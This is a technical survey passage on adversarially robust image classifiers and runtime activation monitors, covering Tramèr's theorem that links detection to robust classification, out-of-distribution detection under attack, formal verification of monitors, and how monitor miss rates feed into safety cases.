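Joint attacks have defeated many detectors, and a theorem suggests why robust ones are so hard to build. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that a detector robust to every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every change up to ε/2. The resulting classifier would need far too much computation to run. But robust classifiers have improved slowly, so if a detector appears to do much better than the best of them, its test results are probably wrong.

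### Robust risk with and without rejection

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as a single system f, which outputs either a class or ⊥, meaning "rejected". The system's risk is the share of unaltered images x for which f(x) ≠ y, where y is the correct class of x. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a system cannot achieve low risk by rejecting everything.

If the system cannot reject, its robust risk at distance ε is the share of images for which

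f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within ε of x.

If it can reject, its robust risk with detection is the share of images for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for at least one x′ within ε of x.

The system may therefore reject any altered image, but it must classify the original correctly. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk. Distance can be L∞, L2 or any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

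A classifier with an activation monitor fits this description if we treat a warning from the monitor as ⊥. The combined system fails on x if the network misclassifies x, the monitor raises a false alarm on x, or the monitor accepts an adversarial input within ε of x.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's classifier receives an image x′, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, and works as follows:

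1. Run the detector on x′. If it outputs a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and output the class it assigns to that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a class at random.

Suppose the detector is robust on the original image x up to distance ε. If it accepts x′, it must give the correct class y, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search in step 2 will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image u instead. By the triangle inequality,

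d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust up to ε and accepts u, so it must assign u the class y. The new classifier is therefore right in every case.

The classifier can therefore fail at distance ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at distance ε, so if the detector's robust risk with detection is β at ε, the classifier's robust risk is at most β at ε/2. On unaltered images, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector because it gives the same answer whenever the detector accepts. Step 2 makes the classifier impractical, since searching exhaustively around an image is intractable when the detector is a deep network.

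Error-correcting codes can correct only about half as many errors as they can detect, for the same reason. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows that an error occurred, whether one digit flipped or two, so the code detects up to two errors. To correct an error, the receiver chooses whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived. This works if one digit flipped. But if the sender transmitted 000 and two digits flipped, the receiver wrongly chooses 111, so the code can correct only one error. In Tramèr's construction, the unaltered images correspond to the valid messages and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors.

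### The converse and its cost

Tramèr also proves the converse. From a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that accepts a prediction only if the classifier gives the same class to every image within ε/2 of the input. If this detector accepts a wrong class for some x′ within ε of x, then with L∞ or L2 distance there is an image halfway between x and x′, within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this halfway image the same wrong class, so it was not robust on x. This detector is also too slow to run exactly.

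The converse construction lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector rejects any image that lies within ε/2 of a different prediction. Its accuracy on unaltered images equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The top classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A detector built from it would have a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 16/255, but it would reject about 20% of all unaltered images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

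### Testing published claims

The theorem lets researchers check a claim about a detector against the longer record of research on robust classifiers. If a team reports 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data achieved about 79%.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the designers' results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Where the designers had not reported a robust error rate, Tramèr estimated it by adding the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This sum can overstate the error by counting an image twice, so the designers' results may imply even higher robustness than Tramèr calculated.

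The table includes the density detector of Feinman and colleagues and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, both described earlier. It also includes detectors that Miller and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Roth and colleagues published between 2017 and 2019.

| Detector | Images | Largest change | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that change, 2022 |
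|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the designers had announced a breakthrough in robust classification. More likely, they tested their detectors against attacks that were too weak. Most used only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, but the theorem covers every possible change to the input within ε.

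Results from joint attacks can fail the test too. Raghuram and colleagues attacked their own detector on CIFAR-10 with L2 changes of up to 4. It missed at most 19% of attacks, with up to 20% false alarms and 5% ordinary errors, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at an L2 size of 2 reached 10%. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

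The test works in only one direction. A claim that passes may still be wrong, because a better attack may exist.

### Today's best classifiers

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train the classifier that tops the RobustBench leaderboard. A modified version scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Robust classifiers are also still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

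The leaderboard covers only 8/255, so it does not directly update Tramèr's 79% at 4/255. The classifier behind that figure reaches at most 64.58% at 8/255 when trained without outside photographs. Today's record is about nine points higher, so the best figure at 4/255 has probably risen too. Some of the old claims would still be remarkable. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's results imply 81% robust classification at 10/255, higher than today's record for the smaller change of 8/255.

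Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. They predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. In a small study, people also gave the original label to only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. If these estimates are correct, a claim of more than about 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 is hard to believe for any detector.

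### What the theorem implies for activation monitors

The theorem does not limit how much a monitor can improve a poor classifier. Designers usually attach monitors to ordinarily trained networks, and RobustBench lists such a network with 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. A monitor could improve on that considerably without the theorem implying any remarkable result.

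However, if a box monitor on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network achieved 80% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, searching for nearby images that the monitor accepts would give a better classifier at 8/255 than adversarial training has produced. It would be surprising if two stored numbers per neuron were enough for that. Tramèr makes a similar point about the surveyed detectors, many of which apply a simple statistical test to a network's activations.

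Rossolini and colleagues' joint attack on their range monitor gives a much less surprising result. Leaving aside the classifier's own errors, their MNIST figures imply a robust accuracy of about 74% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, or 91% after recalibration. This is plausible but not impressive, because the adversarially trained MNIST classifier that Tramèr used for comparison got 94% of digits right with changes of up to 0.25, without any monitor.

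### Limits of the theorem

Tramèr's classifier is too slow for anyone to run, and his theorem leaves open whether a slow robust classifier is much easier to build than a fast one. A detector's designers could argue that it is, but Tramèr knows of no way to turn extra computing time into robustness, and the evidence suggests that the main shortage is of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is with new images. Tramèr's construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only when classifying an image. Bartoldson and colleagues did gain robustness from more computation, but they used it to train larger networks on more images.

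Computing time matters more for provable robustness, because a slow enough program could in principle check every image within a given distance. Even so, the best published results for provable robustness fit the theorem closely. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% provable robust accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 with a detector that has 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the detector 32%.

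The factor of two leaves room for a useful gain. By the converse, the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 can be turned into a slow detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same type of classifier reaches less than 65% at 8/255 without the option to reject. Rejection could therefore add about 14 percentage points of robust accuracy, but the system would classify only about 79% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the classifier alone. A practical monitor might achieve part of that robustness gain.

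The theorem also doesn't cover faults that no attacker has chosen. A monitor can detect darkness, ice on the track or a failing camera well even if it can't withstand every small change to an image. Nor does the theorem cover adversarial patches, because they are usually measured by the size of the area they cover, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs under attack

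Much recent work on robust detection aims instead to recognise unfamiliar inputs even when an attacker has altered them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts images into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, a photograph of a house number is unfamiliar. An attacker can alter that photograph so that the detector accepts it, or alter a picture of a horse so that the detector rejects it.

In this research, the detector is supposed to accept the altered picture of a horse, because a horse is still a familiar object. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) explicitly treats rejecting it as an error. A monitor meant to stop adversarial inputs should reject the same picture if the network misclassifies it. A detector could therefore reject every unfamiliar input and still accept every adversarial version of a familiar one. The results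 are more relevant to novelty detection, the original purpose of box monitors, than to stopping adversarial inputs.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains a network to classify familiar images correctly and to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for a separate collection of unfamiliar images. For both kinds of image, it also penalises the network if a small attack changes its output. The detector then rejects images whose output probabilities are too evenly spread.

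*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that doesn't require retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and computes an existing detector's familiarity score for each copy. It takes the median score and, if this is high enough, adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. The bonus is meant to help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whose scores tend to fluctuate more under noise.

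The table shows the average AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images in six unfamiliar collections when an attacker can make changes of up to 8/255. An AUC near zero means that the attacker has almost completely reversed the ranking. The first two rows are comparison methods from the HALO experiments, and the ROSS row is the best version of ROSS.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
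|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unfamiliar images, no attacks | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training of the classifier only | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |
| ROSS | 0.866 | 0.591 | 0.588 | not reported |

Making the classifier robust does not by itself make the detector robust. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also show this with a small network that sorts points in a plane. When they attacked only familiar points during training, the network classified those points robustly, but small changes to unfamiliar points still got them past the detector. The boundaries for both classification and detection were robust only when training included attacks on both kinds of point.

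HALO does worst when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 other classes, its AUC fell from 0.834 without an attack to 0.489 with both familiar and unfamiliar images attacked. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar collection instead, no method tested exceeded an AUC of 0.5 with both attacked.

The designer of a ROSS detector chooses the amount of noise, and more noise improves robustness but worsens ordinary performance. In one version, light noise gave an AUC of 0.912 without an attack but only 0.189 when the attacker altered the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255. With ten times as much noise, the figures were 0.588 and 0.505. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, even the best version accepted 82% of unfamiliar ones under this attack, and 51% when the alterations were limited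 to 2/255.

Li and colleagues report much lower error rates at 8/255. Their detector is closer to an activation monitor, because it measures how far an image's late-layer activations lie from those of the training images. They train the network on adversarial images and use "sharpness-aware" optimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted about 28% of unfamiliar ones for CIFAR-10 and 50% for CIFAR-100, averaged over five attacks and one test without an attack.

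These averages probably overstate the detector's robustness. The tests used standard attacks for changing a classifier's label, but the detector accepts or rejects inputs based on a distance between activations. An effective attack on the detector should have raised the share of unfamiliar images it accepted, but for CIFAR-100 that share fell from 50.9% without an attack to 48.3% under a standard iterative attack.

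## What can be proved about the inputs a monitor accepts

Unlike failed attacks, a proof can show that a monitor never accepts an adversarial input, because it covers all inputs that meet its assumptions, no matter how an attacker finds them. The value of a proof depends on what it proves. Researchers have proved three kinds of statement about networks combined with a monitor or another detector.

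| Guarantee | What the proof establishes | Does it rule out accepted adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Output guarantee | All activations inside the abstraction lead to an output with a stated property | No |
| No-alarm guarantee | Small changes to a training image never trigger a warning | No |
| Robustness guarantee | For a given image, the system either correctly classifies or rejects every version within ε | Yes, around the images checked |

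### Bounding the output

Proving anything about a network that reads camera images is difficult because the network may have millions of neurons, and nobody can write down "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels. A proof that must cover every combination of pixel values fails on images that no camera would take, such as those without any texture.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues start the proof at a late hidden layer instead, so it involves only the few layers that follow. They record the range of each neuron's values over the training data, then prove the property for all activations within those ranges. A new image might produce activations outside the ranges, so a monitor checks for this at runtime and warns when it happens. Proving a property under an assumption that is checked separately is called assume-guarantee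 reasoning.

They applied the method to an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to steer towards, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Plain boxes were often too coarse for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons' activations. They proved that, as long as the activations stay in the region, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

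An output guarantee also holds against an attacker if the property concerns the output alone. Suppose a controller in the 100-pixel example steers by the difference v2 − v1. This difference is between 1 and 5 everywhere in B's box and between −5 and −1 everywhere in A's box, so no accepted image can produce a command larger than 5 in either direction. At t = 0.09 the attack would produce a command of 5.5, and the monitor warns.

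The guarantee for the Audi network is weaker against an attacker because the property also refers to the road. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to recognise images where "the road bends right" from the same late-layer activations. The proof covers only activations that this second network labels as a right-hand bend, and assumes that it labels every possible image correctly. If a share γ of images are bends that it misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. That probability describes ordinary images, but an attacker can look for an altered picture of a bend that the second network misses, and the proof doesn't apply to that picture. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than guessing, probably because the late layers had discarded the information.

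In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) apply assume-guarantee reasoning to a whole vehicle. They leave the perception network out of the analysis and compute the weakest assumption about its sequence of outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. A runtime monitor can then check the outputs against this assumption. They illustrate the method with an autonomous aircraft.

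### Proving that accepted activations lead to one class

For a classifier, an obvious property to prove is that all activations in a class's abstraction lead to that class. In the 100-pixel example, v2 is at least 3 and v1 is at most 2 in B's box, so v2 > v1 and the network predicts B. The attack still succeeds because an image of A can have activations in B's box. The network then predicts B, as proved, but the prediction is wrong. A property about only activations and outputs can't rule this out because it doesn't refer to what the image shows.

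The same limit applies to proofs that use on/off patterns. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) give each class a single pattern that covers neurons in all hidden layers. A neuron is "on" in the pattern if at least a share δ of the class's training images activate it, and "off" if at least a share δ leave it inactive. The pattern ignores all other neurons. An image follows the pattern if every neuron in the pattern is in the required state. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it.

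The table gives totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images, added up from the published counts for each digit.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a program that either finds a counterexample to a property or proves that none exists. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every possible input following the digit 1's pattern at δ = 0.99 is classified as a 1. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. Proofs about small neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of those images. One test image of a 1 was 0.53 away in L∞ from the closest training image, but that training image had an adversarial input only 0.2 away, so no valid neighbourhood around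 it could include the test image.

If a proof shows that the network classifies every input following a pattern as the same digit, the network must misclassify any image of another digit that follows that pattern. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1. They blame the label more than the network, since such images look alike to people too. A correctly labelled adversarial input can also follow a verified pattern for the wrong digit.

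They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99, whereas at δ = 1 they could construct such an input for any pair. At δ = 0.99, an attacker must therefore leave one digit's pattern to enter another's, but the proof doesn't establish how much the input must change.

Another of their properties is closer to robustness. It holds for an image x of class y if the network assigns class y to every image within ε of x that follows y's pattern. Marabou proved this at ε = 0.3 for six of seven MNIST images that were known to be vulnerable to much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 2,568 ReLU neurons, it succeeded for three of seven images at ε = 0.12, and it checked only one wrong class for each image. The monitor can still accept adversarial inputs when this property holds, because it compares an altered image that the network misclassifies as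 c with c's pattern, while the proof covers only images that follow y's pattern.

### Widening the patterns

Many of the neurons in these patterns are unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, drop one neuron from the pattern at a time, run Marabou again, and restore the neuron if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. The table shows the result for three digits on the network with four layers of 256 neurons.

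| Digit | Neurons in pattern, before and after | Test images covered, before and after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% | 10⁸ times |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% | 10⁶ times |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% | 10⁹ times |

The starting figure for digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the earlier study, and the reason is unclear. The volumes are rough because the method replaces each irregular region of images with a box around one training image. They also measure only growth, not the share of all possible images that a pattern covers. Each digit needed more than 700 runs of the verifier. A faster version, which drops random groups of neurons, needed 25 to 33 runs and reached 93% to 94% coverage.

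Wider patterns, like larger boxes, accept more inputs and so give an attacker more to choose from. The output guarantee doesn't prevent this. For example, a monitor that accepts every image the network labels 0 satisfies the guarantee but never warns.

Geng and colleagues also tested patterns as a defence on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier. They made 100 adversarial versions of each selected image with each of two standard attacks. The patterns rejected all of them, but the attacks were not designed to match any pattern. Geng and colleagues also appear to have compared each altered image with the pattern of its original class, while a monitor would use the predicted class. The test therefore shows that the attacks moved the activations out of the original class's pattern, but not how many entered the pattern of the predicted class.

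*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that uses decision trees to extract rules of the form "these activations imply this class". Its proofs come close to the box monitor's setting. The tool finds the training images that satisfy a rule and draws one box around their pixel values and another around their activations. It then uses Marabou to try to prove that every input inside both boxes gets the same class. On a small MNIST network, the proof for a rule about the digit 5 at the last layer, which has only ten neurons, took 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2 at the layer before, which has 32 neurons, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 in 20 minutes but not 0, 1 or 3.

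A pattern is also specific to one network. For networks that help run computer systems, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives requirements from existing reference algorithms instead. Engineers can apply these requirements to other networks and check them against what they know about the task. Image recognition has no reference algorithm for deciding whether a picture shows a stop sign.

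### No warnings near the training images

The no-alarm guarantee comes from Cheng's monitors, which allow for changes of up to Δ in every pixel of a training image. The calculation behind them tracks a range for each neuron, with a centre and a half-width. If a layer multiplies its inputs by the weights W and adds the constants b, then

new centre = W × old centre + b,

new half-width = |W| × old half-width,

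where |W| contains the weights without their signs. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero, and the next layer repeats the calculation. The true activations always lie within these ranges, but the ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats the neurons as if they could vary independently.

In the 100-pixel example every weight is +1 or −1, so changing each pixel by up to 0.01 moves each activation by at most 1. A training image with activations (4, 1) therefore gets a range of 3 to 5 for v1 and 0 to 2 for v2, which is A's box. A training image of B with activations (1, 4) gives B's box in the same way.

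Cheng's monitor keeps a single region for the whole training set, so it must accept every adversarial input within Δ of a training image. In practice it accepts more. Built from these two images, it would accept any input with both activations between 0 and 5, and the attack would evade it from t = 0.03 to t = 0.08.

Separate boxes for the two classes avoid this problem only while Δ is small. At Δ = 0.015 their limits move out by another 0.5, which closes the gap between them. In a monitor that records on/off patterns, a neuron whose range includes the switching point may be either on or off. If ten neurons have such ranges, one training image adds 1,024 patterns to the record.

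A monitor can also become too tolerant to be useful. In the race-track tests, Cheng found that some monitors raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned.

### Checking every small change to one image

The robustness guarantee is the only one that connects the network's answer to the correct label, because the proof starts from an image whose label is known. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, study networks with an extra output, "abstain", which serves as the detector. Let z_k be the network's score for class k and z_a its score for abstaining. For an image x of class y, the proof must show that

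max(z_y(x′), z_a(x′)) ≥ z_k(x′)

for every wrong class k and every x′ within ε of x. This is almost Tramèr's condition for robustness with detection, but it allows the network to abstain on the unaltered image too.

Baharlouei and colleagues train the network with the interval calculation described above, so that the resulting ranges are narrow enough for a proof. Giving the network several abstain outputs instead of one increased its verified robust accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

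For a box monitor, the verifier would have to show that no x′ within ε of x both gets a wrong class c and has its activations in c's box. The limits of a box are linear constraints, which tools such as Marabou can handle. With ten classes and one box per class, each image needs nine checks, one for each wrong class. Nobody appears to have published these checks for a box monitor.

The proof would cover only the neighbourhoods of the images checked. At runtime, the monitor may receive an image that has already been altered, and it has no access to the original. A designer can still estimate how often the proof succeeds by checking a random sample of new images. If it succeeded for 900 out of 1,000, it would succeed for about 90% of images from the same source, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

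### How much the monitor adds in the 100-pixel example

The robustness radius of the example can be calculated exactly. Let t be the average change to the 50 opposite-weight pixels, counted as positive when it lowers v1 and raises v2. Let s be the average change to the other 50, counted as positive when it raises both activations. As long as neither activation reaches zero, they are

v1 = 4 − 50t + 50s and v2 = 1 + 50t + 50s.

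To enter B's box, v1 must fall to 2 or below, which requires t ≥ 0.04 + s, and v2 must rise to 3 or above, which requires t ≥ 0.04 − s. Together these conditions mean that

t ≥ 0.04 + |s|.

Changing the equal-weight pixels on average therefore never lets the attacker enter the box sooner. ReLU does not affect this result, because it only raises negative values to zero. Without the monitor, the attacker only has to flip the label, which happens at t = 0.03 for any s, so the monitor raises this image's robustness radius by a third, from 0.03 to 0.04, or from 0.21 to 0.28 in L2.

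The next table compares the exact radii with what the interval calculation can prove.

| Statement about every change smaller than ε | True up to | Interval calculation proves it up to |
|---|---|---|
| The network predicts A and the monitor accepts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The network predicts A | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| The network predicts A or the monitor rejects | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the last two rows, the interval calculation proves only half the true radius. It assumes that v1 can be at its lowest while v2 is at its highest, which would require the attacker to darken and brighten the same pixels at once. More exact methods avoid this error but take longer.

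A much simpler monitor would do equally well here. If it stored no training data and rejected every image for which v1 and v2 differ by less than 1, the attack would still need t = 0.04 to get past it. The box monitor's radius depends only on the gap between the two boxes, not on their outer limits.

The gap also protects images that nobody has checked. Any image accepted as A has v1 at least 1 above v2, and any image accepted as B has v2 at least 1 above v1, so changing one into the other requires shifting the difference by at least 2. A change of ε per pixel shifts the difference by at most 100ε, so no change smaller than 0.02 per pixel can turn an image accepted as A into one accepted as B. This robustness guarantee covers every correctly classified image that the monitor accepts, but it depends on knowing how fast the activations can change.

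### Certified detection without a record of the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build detectors on the same argument in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. If the input changes by ε, the network's outputs change by at most Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. To change the label, an attacker must first reduce the original image's margin to zero and then raise the wrong class's score above the others. A limited change to the image can therefore produce only a small margin for the wrong class, so the detector rejects images with small margins.

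In the 100-pixel example, a detector that rejects every image with a margin up to 100ε catches every change of label within ε. For ε = 0.02 the threshold is 2, so the original image, with a margin of 3, passes. For ε = 0.06 the threshold is 6. The detector would catch the attack that reaches the middle of B's box, but it would also reject every image in both boxes, since none has a margin above 5.

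Real networks present the same choice. For SortNet, a type of network designed so that L is 1, Zhang and colleagues could prove that their detector catches every adversarial input within the limit. For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are too large to be useful, so the detector estimates L near each input. On VGG16, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it rejected all the adversarial images tested within the limit, but only 62% to 82% of them also met the condition for a proof.

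The detector can also reject a large share of unaltered images. At an L2 limit of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them on VGG16. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still detected at least 99% of attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 0.5 equals a shift of about 2/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. On a larger ImageNet network, with a limit of 0.1, the detector detected every attack tested and rejected only 3.6% of unaltered images.

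### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Exact verifiers slow down on ReLU networks because they may have to split the problem into two cases whenever they cannot tell whether a neuron is on or off. N undecided neurons can therefore produce up to 2ᴺ cases. A pattern reduces this number by fixing the state of many neurons in advance. But it can also describe a very large region of images, while a proof about small changes to one image covers a tiny region in which most neurons may never switch.

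Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested a better way of choosing which neuron to split on. With up to 30 minutes per problem, Marabou's best setting solved 47 of 235 problems about activation patterns, while the best older method solved 30. For small changes to single images, they used a verifier that runs on graphics processors. It solved 130 of 200 problems on a network for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with a limit of six minutes each. The TinyImageNet and CIFAR networks in that test had between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, could not verify their patterns for VGG-19, even though the patterns covered only its fully connected layers, with 8,192 neurons.

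## What a monitor can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument may rely on a monitor as a safety barrier, a component that stops faults before they cause harm. Suppose a car's perception system is allowed to pass on at most one wrong answer per 10,000 images, but its classifier gets one image in 1,000 wrong. The developer could meet the target by adding a monitor that stops nine errors out of ten. To claim this reduction in the safety case, the developer must state which faults the monitor stops, measure how often it misses them, and show that it doesn't tend to fail on the same inputs as the classifier.

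### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Box monitors were originally designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, which are probably a much more common problem than attacks for most systems. A car, for example, encounters strange objects even when nobody is attacking it. But a safety case usually has to limit wrong answers, and a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one wrongly.

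Guérin and colleagues measured how far detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting a network's errors by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. In each test, they mixed ordinary test images with images from an unfamiliar collection. The detector rejected everything from the unfamiliar collection and accepted everything else. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial versions of ordinary ones.

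The simulated detector rejected every attacked image by definition, so all the missed errors were on ordinary images, and the experiment doesn't show adversarial inputs getting past a detector. The percentages also depend on the mix of images. If a classifier gets 7% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one wrong, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 93% of the errors when half the inputs are unfamiliar, but only 13% when one in 100 is.

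Testing monitors on unfamiliar inputs can also lead to choosing the wrong one. The box monitor was better than its competitors at catching errors, but no better at recognising unfamiliar images.

### Whether a monitor should flag an adversarial input

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar conceded that a detector of unfamiliar inputs arguably does its job when it accepts an adversarial image, because the image is so close to a familiar one. This defence is hard to assess because nobody has defined "familiar" precisely. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of training images. It is much easier to settle whether the network's answer is wrong, because the test images have labels.

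A monitor's contribution to a safety case depends on what the developer claims the monitor does. If the developer claims only that it rejects objects of unknown classes, accepting an adversarial stop sign doesn't contradict the claim, but the safety case needs another barrier against attacks. Testing a monitor on unknown classes doesn't justify crediting it with stopping errors in general.

When a monitor rejects an adversarial input that the network still classifies correctly, the system loses a good answer, although the warning might alert the operator to an attempted attack.

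### Measuring the miss rate

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of a monitor's effect. If every misclassification is equally dangerous, they are simple shares of the test images:

- The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
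- The availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

The miss rate is the residual hazard divided by the sum of the residual hazard and the safety gain. In the general version, the developer estimates how safe the system will be after each prediction, with and without the monitor. Overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement can then count for less than overlooking one on the road. The safety gain can be negative, because a false alarm may put the system in danger.

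Guerin and colleagues stress that the results hold only for one network in one set of operating conditions, and only if the test images represent those conditions. Measuring the miss rate of a monitor on a good classifier also takes many labelled images, because the classifier makes few errors. At one error per 1,000 images, 100,000 labelled images yield about 100 errors. If the monitor misses 10 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

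A rate measured on some threats may not hold for a new one. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of monitor, including the box monitor, on six classifiers and nine threats, three of them adversarial attacks. For each threat, they set the monitor's rejection threshold with and without examples of that threat. The monitors did best when the examples included the threat they would later face. Adding examples of the other eight threats instead did not help as much. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers who don't know what threat to expect set the threshold using ordinary images alone.

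Attackers make this problem worse because they can choose a threat after the developer has fixed the threshold. A miss rate measured on FGSM images may not hold for other attacks. A safety case that covers attacks needs results from joint attacks, but these results give only a lower limit on the miss rate because a stronger attack may exist.

### When one change defeats both components

Engineers multiply the failure rates of two components only if the failures are independent. An activation monitor reads values that the classifier computed, so a single change to the image can both cause a wrong answer and make the activations look normal for that answer, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

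Suppose the classifier gets 1 ordinary input in 1,000 wrong and the monitor misses 10% of those errors. Then 1 input in 10,000 produces an error that gets through, so the monitor reduces errors by a factor of 10. Now suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is also adversarial, that these inputs always fool the classifier, and that the monitor accepts 90% of them. Every 10,000 inputs then produce about 10 ordinary errors and 1 adversarial error. On average, 1.9 of these 11 errors get through, so the monitor reduces errors by a factor of about 5.8.

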